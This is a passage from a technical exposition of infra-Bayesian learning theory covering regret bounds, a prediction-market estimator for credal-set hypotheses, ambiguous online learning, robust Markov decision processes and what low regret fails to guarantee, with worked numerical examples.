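The two-hypothesis example shows that the true regret can be far below the upper bound. If β is 10 and the agent plays 10,000 rounds, ε is about 0.032 and the coefficient is about 0.042, so the first term of the E2D bound is about 840. With the simple 100-play trial described earlier, the agent's regret is at most 40.

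In other classes with a similar coefficient, √T is the correct rate. For the linear hypotheses that IUCB handles, Appel and Kosoy show that the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as ε · ln(1/ε), up to a constant. Their general lower bound gives no useful bound here, but Kosoy and Pathak obtain one from ordinary linear bandits. In the linear problems they study, nature may behave exactly like an ordinary linear bandit, so any algorithm for the robust problem must also solve the ordinary one. Earlier work had already proved that worst-case regret in the ordinary problem grows at least as fast as √T.

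## Estimating the true hypothesis: the cost of a larger class

E2D's regret bound is low only if its estimates stay close to every true hypothesis, which keeps β low, and don't predict much more reward than the agent receives, which keeps α low. Bayes' rule provides such estimates for ordinary hypotheses. For hypotheses that are sets, Appel and Kosoy designed the Robust Universal Estimator, which works like a prediction market.

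### Why likelihood cannot rank sets

Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the latest observation. A credal set assigns a range of probabilities, and no choice from that range works as a score for the hypothesis.

Suppose 8 of 100 barley harvests are poor, and we score each hypothesis by the environment in its set that best fits the record. The neighbour's hypothesis limits poor harvests to 10 per cent, so its best-fitting environment gives each poor harvest a probability of 0.1 and can give every other harvest a probability of 1. Its score is 0.1⁸. The farmer's hypothesis, with a limit of 20 per cent, scores 0.2⁸, which is 256 times as high. The vacuous hypothesis scores 1 on any record, so no hypothesis can score higher than the least informative one. Scoring by the worst-fitting environment doesn't help, because all three hypotheses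 then score zero. Averaging over the set requires weights on its members, which turns the set back into a single distribution.

The difficulty is general. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) cites several proofs that no continuous rule for scoring credal sets can both strictly reward honest reports and meet two other standard requirements.

The Robust Universal Estimator estimates a single distribution for each action and computes how far that distribution lies from each hypothesis's set, rather than scoring the sets.

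### One round of the market

The idea goes back to *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017), which adapted it from work by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The forecast is the price in a market where imaginary gamblers bet against it. Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete hypotheses, some forecaster converges, with probability 1, to every true hypothesis on the list, even if each observation can depend on the forecasts made before it. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The 2025 estimator has explicit bounds, but it predicts only the next observation and needs a finite list.

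Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, and all the wealth in the market adds up to 1. Before each round the estimator posts odds, which are a distribution m over observations for each action. The bettor then finds q, the member of its own set that is closest to m in Hellinger distance. If the agent takes the action and observes o, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

√(q(o) / m(o)) + D²(m, q).

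If m already lies in the set, q equals m and the factor is 1, so the bettor makes no bet. The bettor for the vacuous hypothesis never bets. Bets on actions that the agent didn't take are void.

Suppose two bettors, High and Low, each have half the wealth, and there is one slot machine. High's hypothesis is that the machine pays at least 80 per cent of the time, and Low's is that it pays at most 20 per cent of the time. The estimator chooses the odds that minimise the average squared distance to the bettors' sets, weighted by wealth. By symmetry, it gives the machine a 50 per cent chance of paying. The closest members of the two sets are 80 and 20 per cent, each at a squared distance of 0.051 from 50 per cent.

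| Outcome | High's factor | Low's factor | High's new wealth | Low's new wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine pays | 1.316 | 0.684 | 0.658 | 0.342 |
| Machine doesn't pay | 0.684 | 1.316 | 0.342 | 0.658 |

Each row totals 1. If the machine pays, High has more influence on the next odds, which rise to 60 per cent.

The odds conserve wealth because they minimise a smooth convex function. At the minimum, a small shift towards any outcome leaves the function unchanged to first order. Appel and Kosoy chose the betting rule so that this condition, for each outcome o, is the equation that makes the bettors' gains and losses cancel if o occurs. The 2017 proof needed a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable prices exist, whereas here a computer can find them by convex minimisation.

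### Why no bettor can keep winning

Let |H| be the number of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a bettor that starts with wealth 1/(2|H|), and a pessimistic bettor, described below, starts with the remaining 1/2. No bettor's wealth can be negative or exceed the total of 1, so none can multiply its starting wealth by more than 2|H|.

A true hypothesis gives its bettor an advantage whenever the odds are outside its set. Let f be the bettor's factor in some round, and let d be the squared distance from the odds to the set, averaged over the actions the agent might draw. Then the expected value of 1/f is at most 1 − d, whichever member of the set nature uses. For High, this limit is 0.949. The expected value is 0.90 if the machine pays 80 per cent of the time, and lower if it pays more often.

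This step requires the set to be convex, because nature can produce the average of two members by choosing between them at random. If the set held only two coins, one landing heads 25 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent, odds of 50 per cent would be far from both, yet no bettor could profit from those odds.

Now multiply over all T rounds. The product of the terms (1/f)/(1 − d) has an expected value of at most 1, so the chance that it exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. Otherwise,

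(1 − d₁) · … · (1 − d_T) ≥ δ / (f₁ · … · f_T) ≥ δ / (2|H|).

Since 1 − d is at most e^(−d), taking logarithms gives

d₁ + … + d_T ≤ ln(2|H|/δ).

The left side is the total inaccuracy, so this inequality gives the bound β, which doesn't grow with T. If the odds kept missing a true hypothesis's set by some fixed distance, the bettor for that hypothesis would end up with more wealth than the market contains.

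### The pessimistic bettor

When the odds lie inside every true hypothesis's set but promise too much reward, the bettors for those hypotheses have no reason to bet against them. The pessimistic bettor does. In each round its wealth is multiplied by

1 + s · (predicted reward − actual reward), where s = √(ln 2 / T).

Over 10,000 rounds, s is about 0.0083. With a prediction of 0.9 and a reward of 0.8, the pessimistic bettor's wealth grows by 0.083 per cent per round. The bettor starts with half the total wealth and would hold all of it after about 830 such rounds, so the odds have to come down before then.

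The estimator accounts for this bettor by adding a small penalty for high predicted rewards to the function it minimises. In the earlier example of the risky action, the action pays at least 70 per cent of the time under hypothesis A, while the vacuous-looking hypothesis B allows any probability. The odds start at about 69.3 per cent, just below the edge of A's set, because the pessimistic bettor pulls them down until A's bettor stops them. If the action then pays nothing, A's bettor loses about 1.2 per cent of its wealth to the pessimistic bettor, and the odds fall a little further.

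Since the pessimistic bettor can at most double its wealth, the total by which predicted rewards exceed actual ones is at most 2√(T ln 2). Actual rewards also vary by chance around their expected values, which adds a second term:

α ≤ √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

The market has no optimistic bettor, because E2D's regret bound doesn't penalise predictions that are too low. If a prediction is low enough to contradict a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor corrects it. The market also has a participant that always bets on the uniform distribution. Its wealth can be tiny, because it only keeps the odds of every observation above zero, where the other bettors' factors are defined.

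### A thousand hypotheses or a million

With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, β is ln 200,000, or about 12.2. The squared distance from the estimate to a true hypothesis then averages at most 0.0012 per round. The bound α is about 470, of which 167 comes from the pessimistic bettor's limited wealth and 303 from chance.

With a million hypotheses, β rises to about 19.1. Making the class a thousand times as large adds ln 1,000, or about 7, to the inaccuracy bound and doesn't change α. In the regret bound for E2D, ε = √(β/T) rises from 0.035 to 0.044. The first term of that bound rises by a quarter if the decision-estimation coefficient is proportional to ε and the new hypotheses don't otherwise change it.

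That condition matters because extra hypotheses can make decisions much harder even when they hardly affect estimation. In the lock example, multiplying the number of codes by a thousand adds only 7 to β, but the agent needs a thousand times as many attempts. The coefficient measures this difficulty of finding a good action, since the logarithm measures only how hard it is to predict well.

E2D's bound also contains the term 2Tδ, which is 200 here. Lowering δ to 0.001 reduces that term to 20 but raises α to about 538 and β by 2.3. Overall, the bound is likely to improve.

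Bayesian learning has a similar logarithmic penalty. If the true environment has a prior weight of one in a million, the agent incurs at most about 20 bits of extra log loss. Here, a bettor's starting wealth takes the place of the prior weight. If a bettor starts with wealth w instead of an equal share, the same proof limits the inaccuracy against its hypothesis to ln(1/(wδ)). Designers can therefore give more wealth to hypotheses they expect to be useful, which only slightly loosens the bounds for the others.

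Kusum derives a similar penalty for the predictor with a reflective oracle. The result covers incomplete models that set lower and upper limits on the probability of the next bit. If the limits are computable and the true process obeys them, the forecasts approach the permitted intervals with probability 1. As with the even bits, the penalty is at most the length of the model's description, up to a constant. This length replaces the logarithm of the class size, since picking out one hypothesis from a million takes about 20 bits.

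### Infinite classes

If the class were infinite, each bettor's equal share of the starting money would be zero, so Appel and Kosoy run the market on the finite list of widened hypotheses mentioned earlier. The estimation error depends on the length of this list. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of hypotheses that can be chosen from the class so that every other hypothesis is within Hellinger distance ε of one of them for every action. This distance is symmetric, so two sets are close only if each nearly contains the other.

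The estimator widens each listed set by adding every distribution within ε of it. The resulting bound is

β ≤ 2 ln(2N(ε)/δ) + 8Tε²,

for whichever ε makes it lowest. The last term is the price of widening. An estimate inside the widened set can be up to ε from the listed set, which can be another ε from the true one, and the proof loses some constant factors when it combines squared distances. The bound on α stays the same.

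One example is the class that contains, for every number p from 0 to 1, the hypothesis that the risky action pays with a probability of at least p. The best ε for 10,000 rounds is about 0.0035, and 158 hypotheses are enough to cover the class. Their values of p are about one percentage point apart in the middle of the range and closer together near the ends. With δ = 0.01, β is about 21.7, only slightly more than for a finite class of a million hypotheses. For a million rounds, the number of hypotheses in the cover grows to 1,571 and β to 26.3.

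Here N(ε) grows in proportion to 1/ε. If two independent numbers described each hypothesis, it would typically grow as 1/ε², and so on. The Minkowski–Bouligand dimension, also known as the box-counting dimension, captures this exponent:

dimension = lim sup, as ε → 0, of ln N(ε) / ln(1/ε).

The definition in the June 2025 version of Appel and Kosoy's paper has N(ε) in the numerator instead of ln N(ε). This must be a misprint, because the printed ratio would be infinite even for the class of floors, whose dimension is 1. The paper's next step also replaces ln N(ε) with the dimension times ln(1/ε), which works only if the definition uses the logarithm.

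Because the best ε shrinks as 1/√T, β grows in proportion to the dimension times ln T. Making the lifetime 100 times as long adds about 4.6 per dimension to β, as it did for the floors. β is still small compared with T, but unlike β for a finite class, it never stops growing.

For the linear hypotheses that IUCB handles, Appel and Kosoy prove that

N(ε) ≤ (4(1/sine + 1)RZ/ε² + 1)^Z,

so the dimension is at most 2Z. For the patient with three symptoms, where Z is 10, R at most 12 and the sine 1, this gives a β of about 330 over 10,000 months. The average squared distance is then at most 0.033 a month. That is still a large error: a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time is at about that squared distance from a fair one.

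### When hypotheses allow several answers

The market's single distribution only has to lie inside the true sets. Learning what those sets allow is harder. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies this problem without probabilities or rewards. One motive was to find partial models that don't depend on the agent's goals, so that a learner might build a larger model one part at a time.

In each round the learner sees an instance x, predicts a set of labels α (unrelated to the optimism bound), and then sees one label y. A hypothesis h assigns to each instance the set of labels it allows. If h is true, the prediction succeeds when

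y ∈ α ⊆ h(x).

The prediction must include the label that occurs and no label that the hypothesis forbids. Kosoy calls leaving out the label that occurs an overconfidence mistake and including a forbidden label an underconfidence mistake. One example is a program that compresses Python code without knowing the language. Once it has learned the rule, it predicts only "=" after "2=", because no other symbol can follow, but leaves several symbols open after "2==", because a digit or a letter could come next.

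As with credal sets, the learner may never discover the labels in h(x) that nature doesn't choose, but a smaller prediction still succeeds if it contains the label that occurs. The learner also never sees its underconfidence mistakes, because the observed label doesn't reveal which others were impossible.

For example, an endless street might have one house where the light is on every evening, while the light in any other house may be on or off. Each hypothesis names a different house as the exception. Every evening the learner hears a house number and predicts "on" or "on or off". If it predicts "on" and the light is off, it has made a mistake but ruled out that house. If it predicts "on or off" for the special house, it has also made a mistake, and it learns nothing definite.

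A reasonable learner predicts "on or off" for the first 100 visits to a house, and switches to "on" if the light has been on every time. Over 10,000 evenings, it makes at most 100 mistakes about the special house. It can make only one about any other house, and only after 100 visits, so it makes fewer than 100 of those. No learner can guarantee fewer than 100 mistakes, because an adversary can keep visiting one house with the light on. If the learner predicts "on or off" 100 times, that house is the special one. If the learner predicts "on" before then, the light is off that evening and the adversary moves to a new house. Either way, the learner makes at least 100 mistakes. In general, the number of mistakes grows as √N over N rounds.

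Kosoy proves that, for a finite set of labels, only three rates of growth are possible, up to logarithmic factors.

| Mistakes in N rounds | Ambiguous Littlestone dimension | Ordinary Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|
| At most a constant | Finite | Finite |
| About √N | Infinite | Finite |
| N | Infinite | Infinite |

Both dimensions describe an adversary's strategies as trees. Each branching point is an instance, each branch is a label, and each path ends in a hypothesis that allows all the labels along it. The ordinary dimension treats a whole permitted set as one label, as if the learner saw the set after each round. On the street this dimension is 1, because a learner who saw the sets would predict "on or off" for every new house, remember the answers, and make only one mistake. The ambiguous dimension uses single labels and counts only the steps where the learner can make a mistake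 under the hypothesis at the end of the path. It equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. On the street it is infinite, because the adversary can force any number of mistakes given enough rounds.

In the third row, the learner can be wrong every time if every assignment of permitted sets to houses is a hypothesis, because what it learns about one house gives it no information about the next. Classical online learning has only the first and last rows.

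The number of mistakes also grows differently with the size of the class. In ordinary online learning, a learner with 1,000 hypotheses makes at most about 10 mistakes, since each mistake can rule out half of those that remain. In the ambiguous version, a learner can make 999 mistakes on a street with 1,000 houses if the game lasts a million rounds. For shorter games, a second bound that grows as √(N ln|H|) can be lower. The market estimator's logarithmic dependence on class size therefore relies on what it has to predict. Its odds need only lie inside the true sets, so they can ignore possibilities that the sets allow.

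The market gives more influence to a true hypothesis that its odds don't adequately reflect, and one of Kosoy's algorithms does something similar. Whenever the algorithm's prediction includes a label that a surviving hypothesis forbids, it increases that hypothesis's weight. If the hypothesis is true, the learner has just made a mistake it can't detect, and the extra weight makes it less likely to repeat that mistake.

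The √N rate also appears in apple tasting, an older problem in which a learner predicts whether an apple is good but finds out the truth only if it makes one of the two predictions. Kosoy shows how to translate any apple-tasting class into an ambiguous one with the same optimal number of mistakes for deterministic learners. In the street example, predicting "on" is like tasting the apple, since the adversary has to reveal information only when the learner makes that prediction.

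The theory assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true, and Kosoy reports that the usual methods for dropping this assumption don't seem to work. Extending the theory to hypotheses that predict sets of distributions would bring it closer to infra-Bayesianism, but how to do this is also an open problem. The theory hasn't yet yielded efficient algorithms for learning a model part by part. Kosoy now considers an easier version more natural, in which the learner names a single label that the true hypothesis allows. On the street, such a learner could say "on" every evening and never be wrong. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares what learners that name one label can achieve with three kinds of feedback: one correct label, one correct label plus whether their own answer was correct, and the whole set of correct labels.

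## Environments with states: robust Markov decision processes

The rates of learning in the last few sections apply when each round starts afresh, so an action never changes what the agent can do later. In many tasks, an action has effects that last only until the task ends. Appel and Kosoy extend their theory to such tasks by treating each complete task as one round.

### A machine that wears out

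A robust Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions, and the agent observes the current state. An episode has H steps. For each step, state and action, the process specifies a credal set of joint distributions over the reward and the next state. At each step, nature picks a distribution from the relevant set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

Suppose a workshop rents a machine for three days at a time, and each rental starts with a machine in good condition. The machine can be good, worn or broken, and each day the workshop either runs it or services it. Running a good or worn machine earns 0.3 that day. A good machine that runs has at most a 50 per cent chance of being worn the next day, and a worn machine that runs has at most an 80 per cent chance of breaking. Servicing a worn machine earns 0.1 and makes it good again. Servicing a good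 one earns nothing and keeps it good. A broken machine earns nothing and stays broken.

The worst-case value of a state is the most that the agent can guarantee itself from there to the end of the episode. It follows by working backwards from the last day:

V_h(s) = max over a of min over μ in M(h, s, a) of E_μ[r + V_{h+1}(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and the value after the last step is zero.

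| Day | Good | Worn | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 (run) | – | – |
| 2 | 0.6 (run) | 0.4 (service) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 (run) | 0.3 (run) | 0 |

On the second day, running a worn machine guarantees 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.36, while servicing it guarantees 0.4. On the first day, running the machine earns 0.3 and leaves it good or worn with equal probability in the worst case, which adds an average of 0.5.

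If we treat each episode as one round, the "action" is a policy for the whole episode, which sets the probability of running the machine on each day in each state. The "observation" is the trajectory, the full list of states, actions and rewards. The credal set for a policy contains every distribution over trajectories that nature can produce against it. In the example, the best policy has a worst-case value of 0.8, which is the maximin value of the hypothesis.

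With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4^100 policies even without randomising, far too many to try one by one. But the workshop doesn't have to learn about each policy separately, because what it sees after running a worn machine is relevant to every policy that runs worn machines.

### The regret bound

For S states, A actions and T episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove that some algorithm has regret of at most

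Õ(√(H²S³AT)).

The best earlier bound, from Tian and colleagues, was Õ(H²S^(1/3)A^(1/3)T^(2/3)). The new bound reduces the power of T from ⅔ to ½ but grows faster with the number of states.

The two bounds also use different scales. Tian and colleagues let each step bring a reward of up to 1, so an episode can bring up to H. Appel and Kosoy assume that the process is 1-bounded, which means that nature always has a way to hold the expected reward from any point to the end of the episode to at most 1. The rewards the agent actually receives may add up to more. This assumption accounts for one factor of H. If each step brings at most 1/H, as in the workshop, rescaling the rewards turns the earlier bound into H·S^(1/3)A^(1/3)T^(2/3). The new bound is then smaller once

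T > S⁷A.

If a single step can give the whole reward of 1, the earlier bound still has its extra factor of H, and the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶.

The table applies the first comparison to three problems, omitting constants and logarithms. A bound is informative once it is below T, the most the agent could lose.

| Steps, states, actions | Episodes until the earlier bound is informative | Until the new bound is informative | Until the new bound is smaller |
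|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2 (the workshop) | 162 | 486 | 4,374 |
| 10, 10, 4 | 40,000 | 400,000 | 40 million |
| 20, 100, 10 | 8 million | 4 billion | 10^15 |

The new bound is therefore an improvement for small problems and very long runs. With the constants from the proofs, the new bound for the workshop becomes informative only after about seven million rentals.

Appel and Kosoy's description of the setting of Tian and colleagues as a special case of their own needs a qualification, because the players in those games move at the same time, while nature in a robust process sees the action first. The minimax value of a game can therefore be higher than the maximin value of the corresponding process, as in rock-paper-scissors. Conversely, any robust process can be written as a simultaneous game in which the opponent chooses in advance how to respond to each possible action.

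### Why the regret grows as √T

The proof uses E2D, the algorithm built on the decision-estimation coefficient, with a different measure of error. This error is the squared Hellinger distance from the estimated distribution of the next reward and state to the hypothesis's credal set, summed over the steps of the episode.

For a fixed number γ, the agent looks for a policy whose regret under any hypothesis exceeds γ times that hypothesis's distance from the estimate by as little as possible. Appel and Kosoy treat the choice of action in each state as a small bandit problem, and add a bonus to the state's value for what the agent could learn there. If the policy reaches the state with probability P, the bonus is at most 2A/(γP). A rarely visited state can have a large bonus, but the agent collects it just as rarely, so its expected contribution is at most 2A/γ. There are HS combinations of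 step and state, and the start of the episode adds 2/γ. The excess is therefore at most 2(HSA + 1)/γ. The best choice of γ gives

dec(ε) ≤ min over γ of (2(HSA + 1)/γ + γε²) = 2√(2(HSA + 1)) · ε.

The coefficient is at most proportional to ε, the rate that gives regret of order √T if the estimates are good enough.

### One action and one inequality per state

Good estimates are hard to obtain because the class of all 1-bounded processes is infinite-dimensional. A credal set can be any closed convex shape, with any number of corners, so no fixed number of parameters can describe them all. Covering the infinite class with a finite list of widened hypotheses therefore gives no useful bound.

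Appel and Kosoy avoid this by replacing each process M with a weaker one, M′, that predicts much less. For each step and state, M′ has one recommended action, the one that is best under M in the worst case. After any other action, M′ allows every distribution. After the recommended action, it requires only that

E[r + V_{h+1}(s′)] ≥ V_h(s),

where the values V are those of M.

On the workshop's first day, the recommended action is to run the machine. M′ requires the day's earnings plus the value of the next state to average at least 0.8, where a good machine is worth 0.6, a worn one 0.4 and a broken one 0. The table shows what each hypothesis allows.

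| Result of running the machine on day 1 | Earnings plus next value | Allowed by M | Allowed by M′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 0.3, worn half the time | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Earns 0.3, breaks one time in six, otherwise good | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| Earns 0.2, always stays good | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| Earns 0.4, always worn | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| Earns 0.3, worn 80 per cent of the time | 0.74 | No | No |

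M′ contains no separate forecast of wear, breakage or earnings. It limits only the combination that matters to the guarantee.

One reason low regret against M′ implies low regret against M is that M refines M′, so M′ is true whenever M is. For the recommended action, every distribution in M's credal set satisfies the inequality, because V_h(s) is the lowest value of the left side over that set. For other actions, there is no inequality to satisfy.

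The other reason is that M and M′ have the same maximin value. An agent that follows the recommendations under M′ is guaranteed V_h(s) at every step, and so 0.8 from the start. No policy guarantees more, because any other action might earn nothing and lead to the worst state. For any environment θ consistent with M, the agent's shortfall is therefore

T · V(M) − E_θ[total reward] = T · V(M′) − E_θ[total reward] ≤ Reg(π, M′, T).

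The agent also loses nothing in a more favourable environment. If the machine in fact wears with a probability of at most 10 per cent, a more specific process is also true, and the class contains a weaker version of that process, which guarantees 0.88.

This is useful to anyone who designs hypotheses. To secure a guarantee, a hypothesis doesn't have to describe how the world works. It is enough to name one action for each situation, with a lower limit on the immediate reward plus the value of where the action leads. Each limit takes S + 1 numbers, one for each possible next state and one for the total, so a complete hypothesis takes HS(S + 1). The inaccuracy bound β of the estimator is of the same order, HS², apart from logarithms. With ε = √(β/T), the main term of the E2D bound is of order

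T · √(HSA) · √(HS²/T) = √(H²S³AT).

Lower limits on reward made learning very slow in the earlier example with actions in 100 dimensions. They do less harm here because each state has only A actions to try, and the factor HSA in the coefficient already accounts for trying them.

A drawback of M′ is that its numbers are values, so they depend on the agent's goal. If the goal changed to include the workshop's electricity bill, the limits on wear in M would still hold, but we would have to work out every inequality in M′ again.

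### The cost in computation

The estimator is a prediction market like the one for bandits, except that a typical bettor bets on just one of a hypothesis's inequalities, which covers one step, state and action. Other bettors profit if the estimate overstates how often the agent reaches a state. Because each inequality includes a value for every possible next state, the number of bettors grows exponentially with the number of states. With the workshop's three states and 10,000 rentals, the construction already needs tens of billions of bettors.

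The policy is also hard to find because it depends on the bonuses, which in turn depend on how often the policy visits each state. Appel and Kosoy use a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable policy exists, but the theorem provides no fast way to compute it.

The algorithm of Tian and colleagues is efficient. It stores one value for each step and state, plus a score for each action available there, and updates them after every visit. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order √T with a factor polynomial in H, S and A. They mention one that does so for games, but it assumes the learner sees the opponent's actions, which makes little sense when the opponent stands for whatever the agent can't model.

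Liu and colleagues explain why it is hard to improve on T^(2/3) regret with separate learners for each state. Suppose a state causes no loss for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. The average loss there is still only 0.01 at the end. Over those last episodes, the losses reported to the learner at the previous step total at most 100, when the true total is 10,000. Discarding old data sooner would reduce this delay but make the estimates noisier. If the learner keeps data from W of K episodes, the delay adds about W to the regret and the noise adds about K/√W. The two are equal when W is K^(2/3), so their sum is also K^(2/3), up to a constant. Liu and colleagues prove that their own earlier algorithm, which restarts its learners periodically, cannot do better than this.

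Their new algorithm, from November 2026, also scores complete tables of predicted losses by how well the whole episode went. Its regret is Õ(H^(3/2)S√(AK)), where S counts the states at all steps together and each step can cause a loss of up to 1. In Appel and Kosoy's units, this is their bound multiplied by √(H/S), so it is lower if there are more states than steps. However, the opponent is somewhat weaker because it fixes a rule for each step and state before the episode begins, whereas nature in a robust process can also react to earlier events in the same episode. Liu and colleagues list finding an efficient version as an open problem.

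*ORVIT* (2025) and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) study a different problem. The agent learns from one fixed environment, and regret measures how badly its policies would do if the environment changed for the worse. Nature never acts against the agent while it learns, so these results don't settle what is possible when it does.

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, study environments in which losses may change arbitrarily but an adversary controls the transitions at only a few fixed steps of each episode, as when one router in a network is vulnerable. Regret against the best policy in hindsight is exponential in H if every transition is adversarial, but they show that in this setting it is exponential only in the number of adversarial steps. When these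 steps are consecutive, each additional one multiplies the bound by √(SA), or about 6 with 10 states and 4 actions. An agent that knows most of its world is stable can therefore aim for more than the maximin value. Their main algorithms require knowledge of which steps are adversarial, and removing that requirement raises the regret rate to K^(2/3).

### What the fresh start hides

Within a rental, a broken machine is a trap because the workshop cannot repair it. But the loss is less than one episode's earnings, since the next machine arrives in good condition. The agent can therefore break a few machines to learn how they wear without losing too much. If the agent has only a single long episode, T is 1 and the bound is at least H, which is more than the agent could lose. Kosoy's theorem on communicating infra-POMDPs doesn't need resets, but it requires that the agent be able to return from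 every state, and it gives no rate.

Dividing a continuous life into episodes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the workshop owns its machine, counts every three days as an episode, and breaks the machine in the first week. If its hypothesis is that each episode starts with a good machine, the hypothesis is now false and its guarantee no longer applies. If the hypothesis allows an episode to start with a broken machine, its maximin value is zero, and every policy has zero regret against it. Tian and colleagues let an adversary choose the starting state, but they measure regret from that state. By that measure, the workshop would have no regret in any later episode, although it would never earn anything again.

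## What low regret does not guarantee

A regret bound limits an agent's total loss, but it doesn't determine which actions the agent takes. A policy can satisfy the bound and still make an obvious mistake in every round. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* examines which mistakes the bound rules out when no hypothesis fully describes the environment. Its examples use losses instead of rewards, so Nature maximizes the agent's total loss, and regret is the loss beyond what a true hypothesis guarantees.

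### A mistake the agent never has to correct

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, X with loss 0 and Y with loss 1. After each action, the agent sees a good or a bad observation. For now, the observation adds no loss and doesn't depend on what the agent did. The agent should always play X, but it plays Y as long as the observations alternate strictly between good and bad, and X forever after the first deviation.

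This policy has very low regret if the hypothesis class contains only ordinary bandits. Under any bandit, the observations are independent draws while the agent repeats one action, so strict alternation soon breaks down. If good and bad are equally likely, the policy plays Y for two rounds on average, and no bandit raises that average above about 2.2. But if the environment does alternate, the agent plays Y forever. A little noise in the environment does not remove the problem. Matolcsi shows that a policy with the same flaw can tolerate exceptions to the pattern, provided they become rarer as the history grows.

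A broader class of hypotheses has the same problem on other sequences. An agent that learns all finite-state processes can't make this mistake on the alternating sequence, because a two-state process describes that sequence exactly. But the agent can still make the mistake on a sequence that is bad at every square-free position and good elsewhere. (A number is square-free if no square above 1 divides it, so 6 is square-free and 8 is not.) No finite-state process is likely to produce this sequence for long, so a policy that plays Y throughout has low regret against every such process.

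Matolcsi concedes that the example is contrived, since there is no clear reason why anyone would end up with such a policy. It is still concerning because a regular pattern like this one could easily occur in the world even if none of the agent's hypotheses generates it. A random string that triggered a flaw would be much less worrying, because the world would be unlikely to produce it.

### The same mistake with infra-bandits

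Now suppose a bad observation carries a loss of 10 and a good one carries none, while playing Y still carries a loss of 1. Each hypothesis is an infra-bandit in which a bad observation has probability at most b after either action. The agent can keep its expected loss to at most 10b per round by always playing X. Nature could alternate good and bad observations to make the flawed policy play Y, but this never adds much to the policy's loss.

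If b is 99 per cent or less, nature can't keep the pattern going. Every second observation has to be bad, and each time there is at least a 1 per cent chance that it isn't, so the pattern lasts at most 200 rounds on average. If b is above 99 per cent, nature can do more harm by making nearly every observation bad. The agent then loses at least 9.9 per round, compared with only 6 under alternation (5 from the observations and 1 from playing Y). The flawed policy therefore has low regret against every one of these hypotheses.

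This argument requires each hypothesis to set the same limits after both actions, which infra-bandits in general don't do. Under one infra-bandit, X always brings a good observation and Y may bring anything. X then guarantees no loss, but the flawed policy never tries X while the pattern lasts, and loses 6 per round. The agent can avoid this by also trying X occasionally during the pattern, including in rounds when a bad observation is due, and switching to a good learning policy once the pattern breaks. If X does limit bad observations, these trials soon break the pattern. An agent can therefore have low regret over all infra-bandits and still play Y in almost every round of an alternating environment.

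### What a partial hypothesis repairs

Partial hypotheses do help with the square-free sequence. Suppose the class includes the hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 is good, while the others may be anything. This hypothesis is true of the sequence, and an agent can represent it with a clock that counts to 36.

Under this hypothesis, nature can make two thirds of the observations bad, so an agent that always plays X loses 6.67 per round. If nature produces the square-free sequence, only about 60.8 per cent are bad. This drop of 5.9 percentage points reduces the loss by 0.59 per round, but the sequence also makes the flawed policy play Y, which adds 1 per round. The policy's regret is therefore about 0.41 per round for as long as it runs, so a policy with low regret against this hypothesis cannot have the flaw.

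The table shows how much the hypothesis has to cover before nature gains from the trick. The flawed policy always loses 7.08 per round on the square-free sequence.

| Positions that must be good | Share that nature can make bad | Loss per round that X guarantees | Regret per round from the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | None |
| Multiples of 4 | 75% | 7.50 | None |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 66.7% | 6.67 | 0.41 |
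| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 64% | 6.40 | 0.68 |

Knowing only about the multiples of 4 isn't enough. Nature would then give up 1.42 per round to gain 1, so the flawed policy has no regret.

Even the better hypotheses permit some avoidable loss. On the square-free sequence, an agent that plays Y in 58 per cent of rounds loses 6.66 per round, just within the 6.67 that the third hypothesis guarantees. Adding the multiples of 25 reduces the permitted share of Y to about 32 per cent. An agent with low regret can still have an avoidable loss of any amount up to the difference between the loss that the best true hypothesis guarantees and the loss of an agent that made no mistakes in the same environment.

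The same limitation applies to prediction. Suppose an agent has to guess each bit of a sequence that is 1 at square-free positions and 0 elsewhere, and its class includes the hypothesis that every fourth bit is 0. Low regret guarantees that the agent gets at least about a quarter of the bits right in the long run, but these need not be the bits at every fourth position. Always guessing 1 meets the guarantee, since it is right 60.8 per cent of the time, but it is wrong at every fourth position. Matolcsi would have preferred a guarantee about the bits at those positions. Kosoy disagrees, because the agent's overall performance is what matters, and in some environments a wrong guess at one position could make other bits easier to predict.

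According to Matolcsi, the main hope of the theory is a class of partial hypotheses that is small enough for an agent to hold but still approximates every environment the agent is likely to meet. Nobody has defined which environments those are. The square-free example shows that an approximation is good enough only if the part it leaves unexplained is worth less than the mistake one wants to exclude.

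### The hot stove

Matolcsi argues that the slack conflicts with the theory's original purpose. People learn that a hot stove burns them and stop touching it, even if they know little about the rest of the world. An infra-Bayesian agent was supposed to be able to do the same.

Suppose that touching the stove causes a loss of 1 per day, and that the agent's best true hypothesis allows all other events together to cause a loss of up to 10 per day. The agent can guarantee a daily loss of at most 10 by avoiding the stove. If the other events cause a loss of 10, an agent that touches the stove loses 11 and has regret. If they cause a loss of only 4, it can touch the stove every day and lose 5, which is still below the guaranteed limit of 10. Its regret is then zero, though it has learned nothing new about stoves. Low regret therefore rules out touching the stove only when the other losses are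 close to the worst case.

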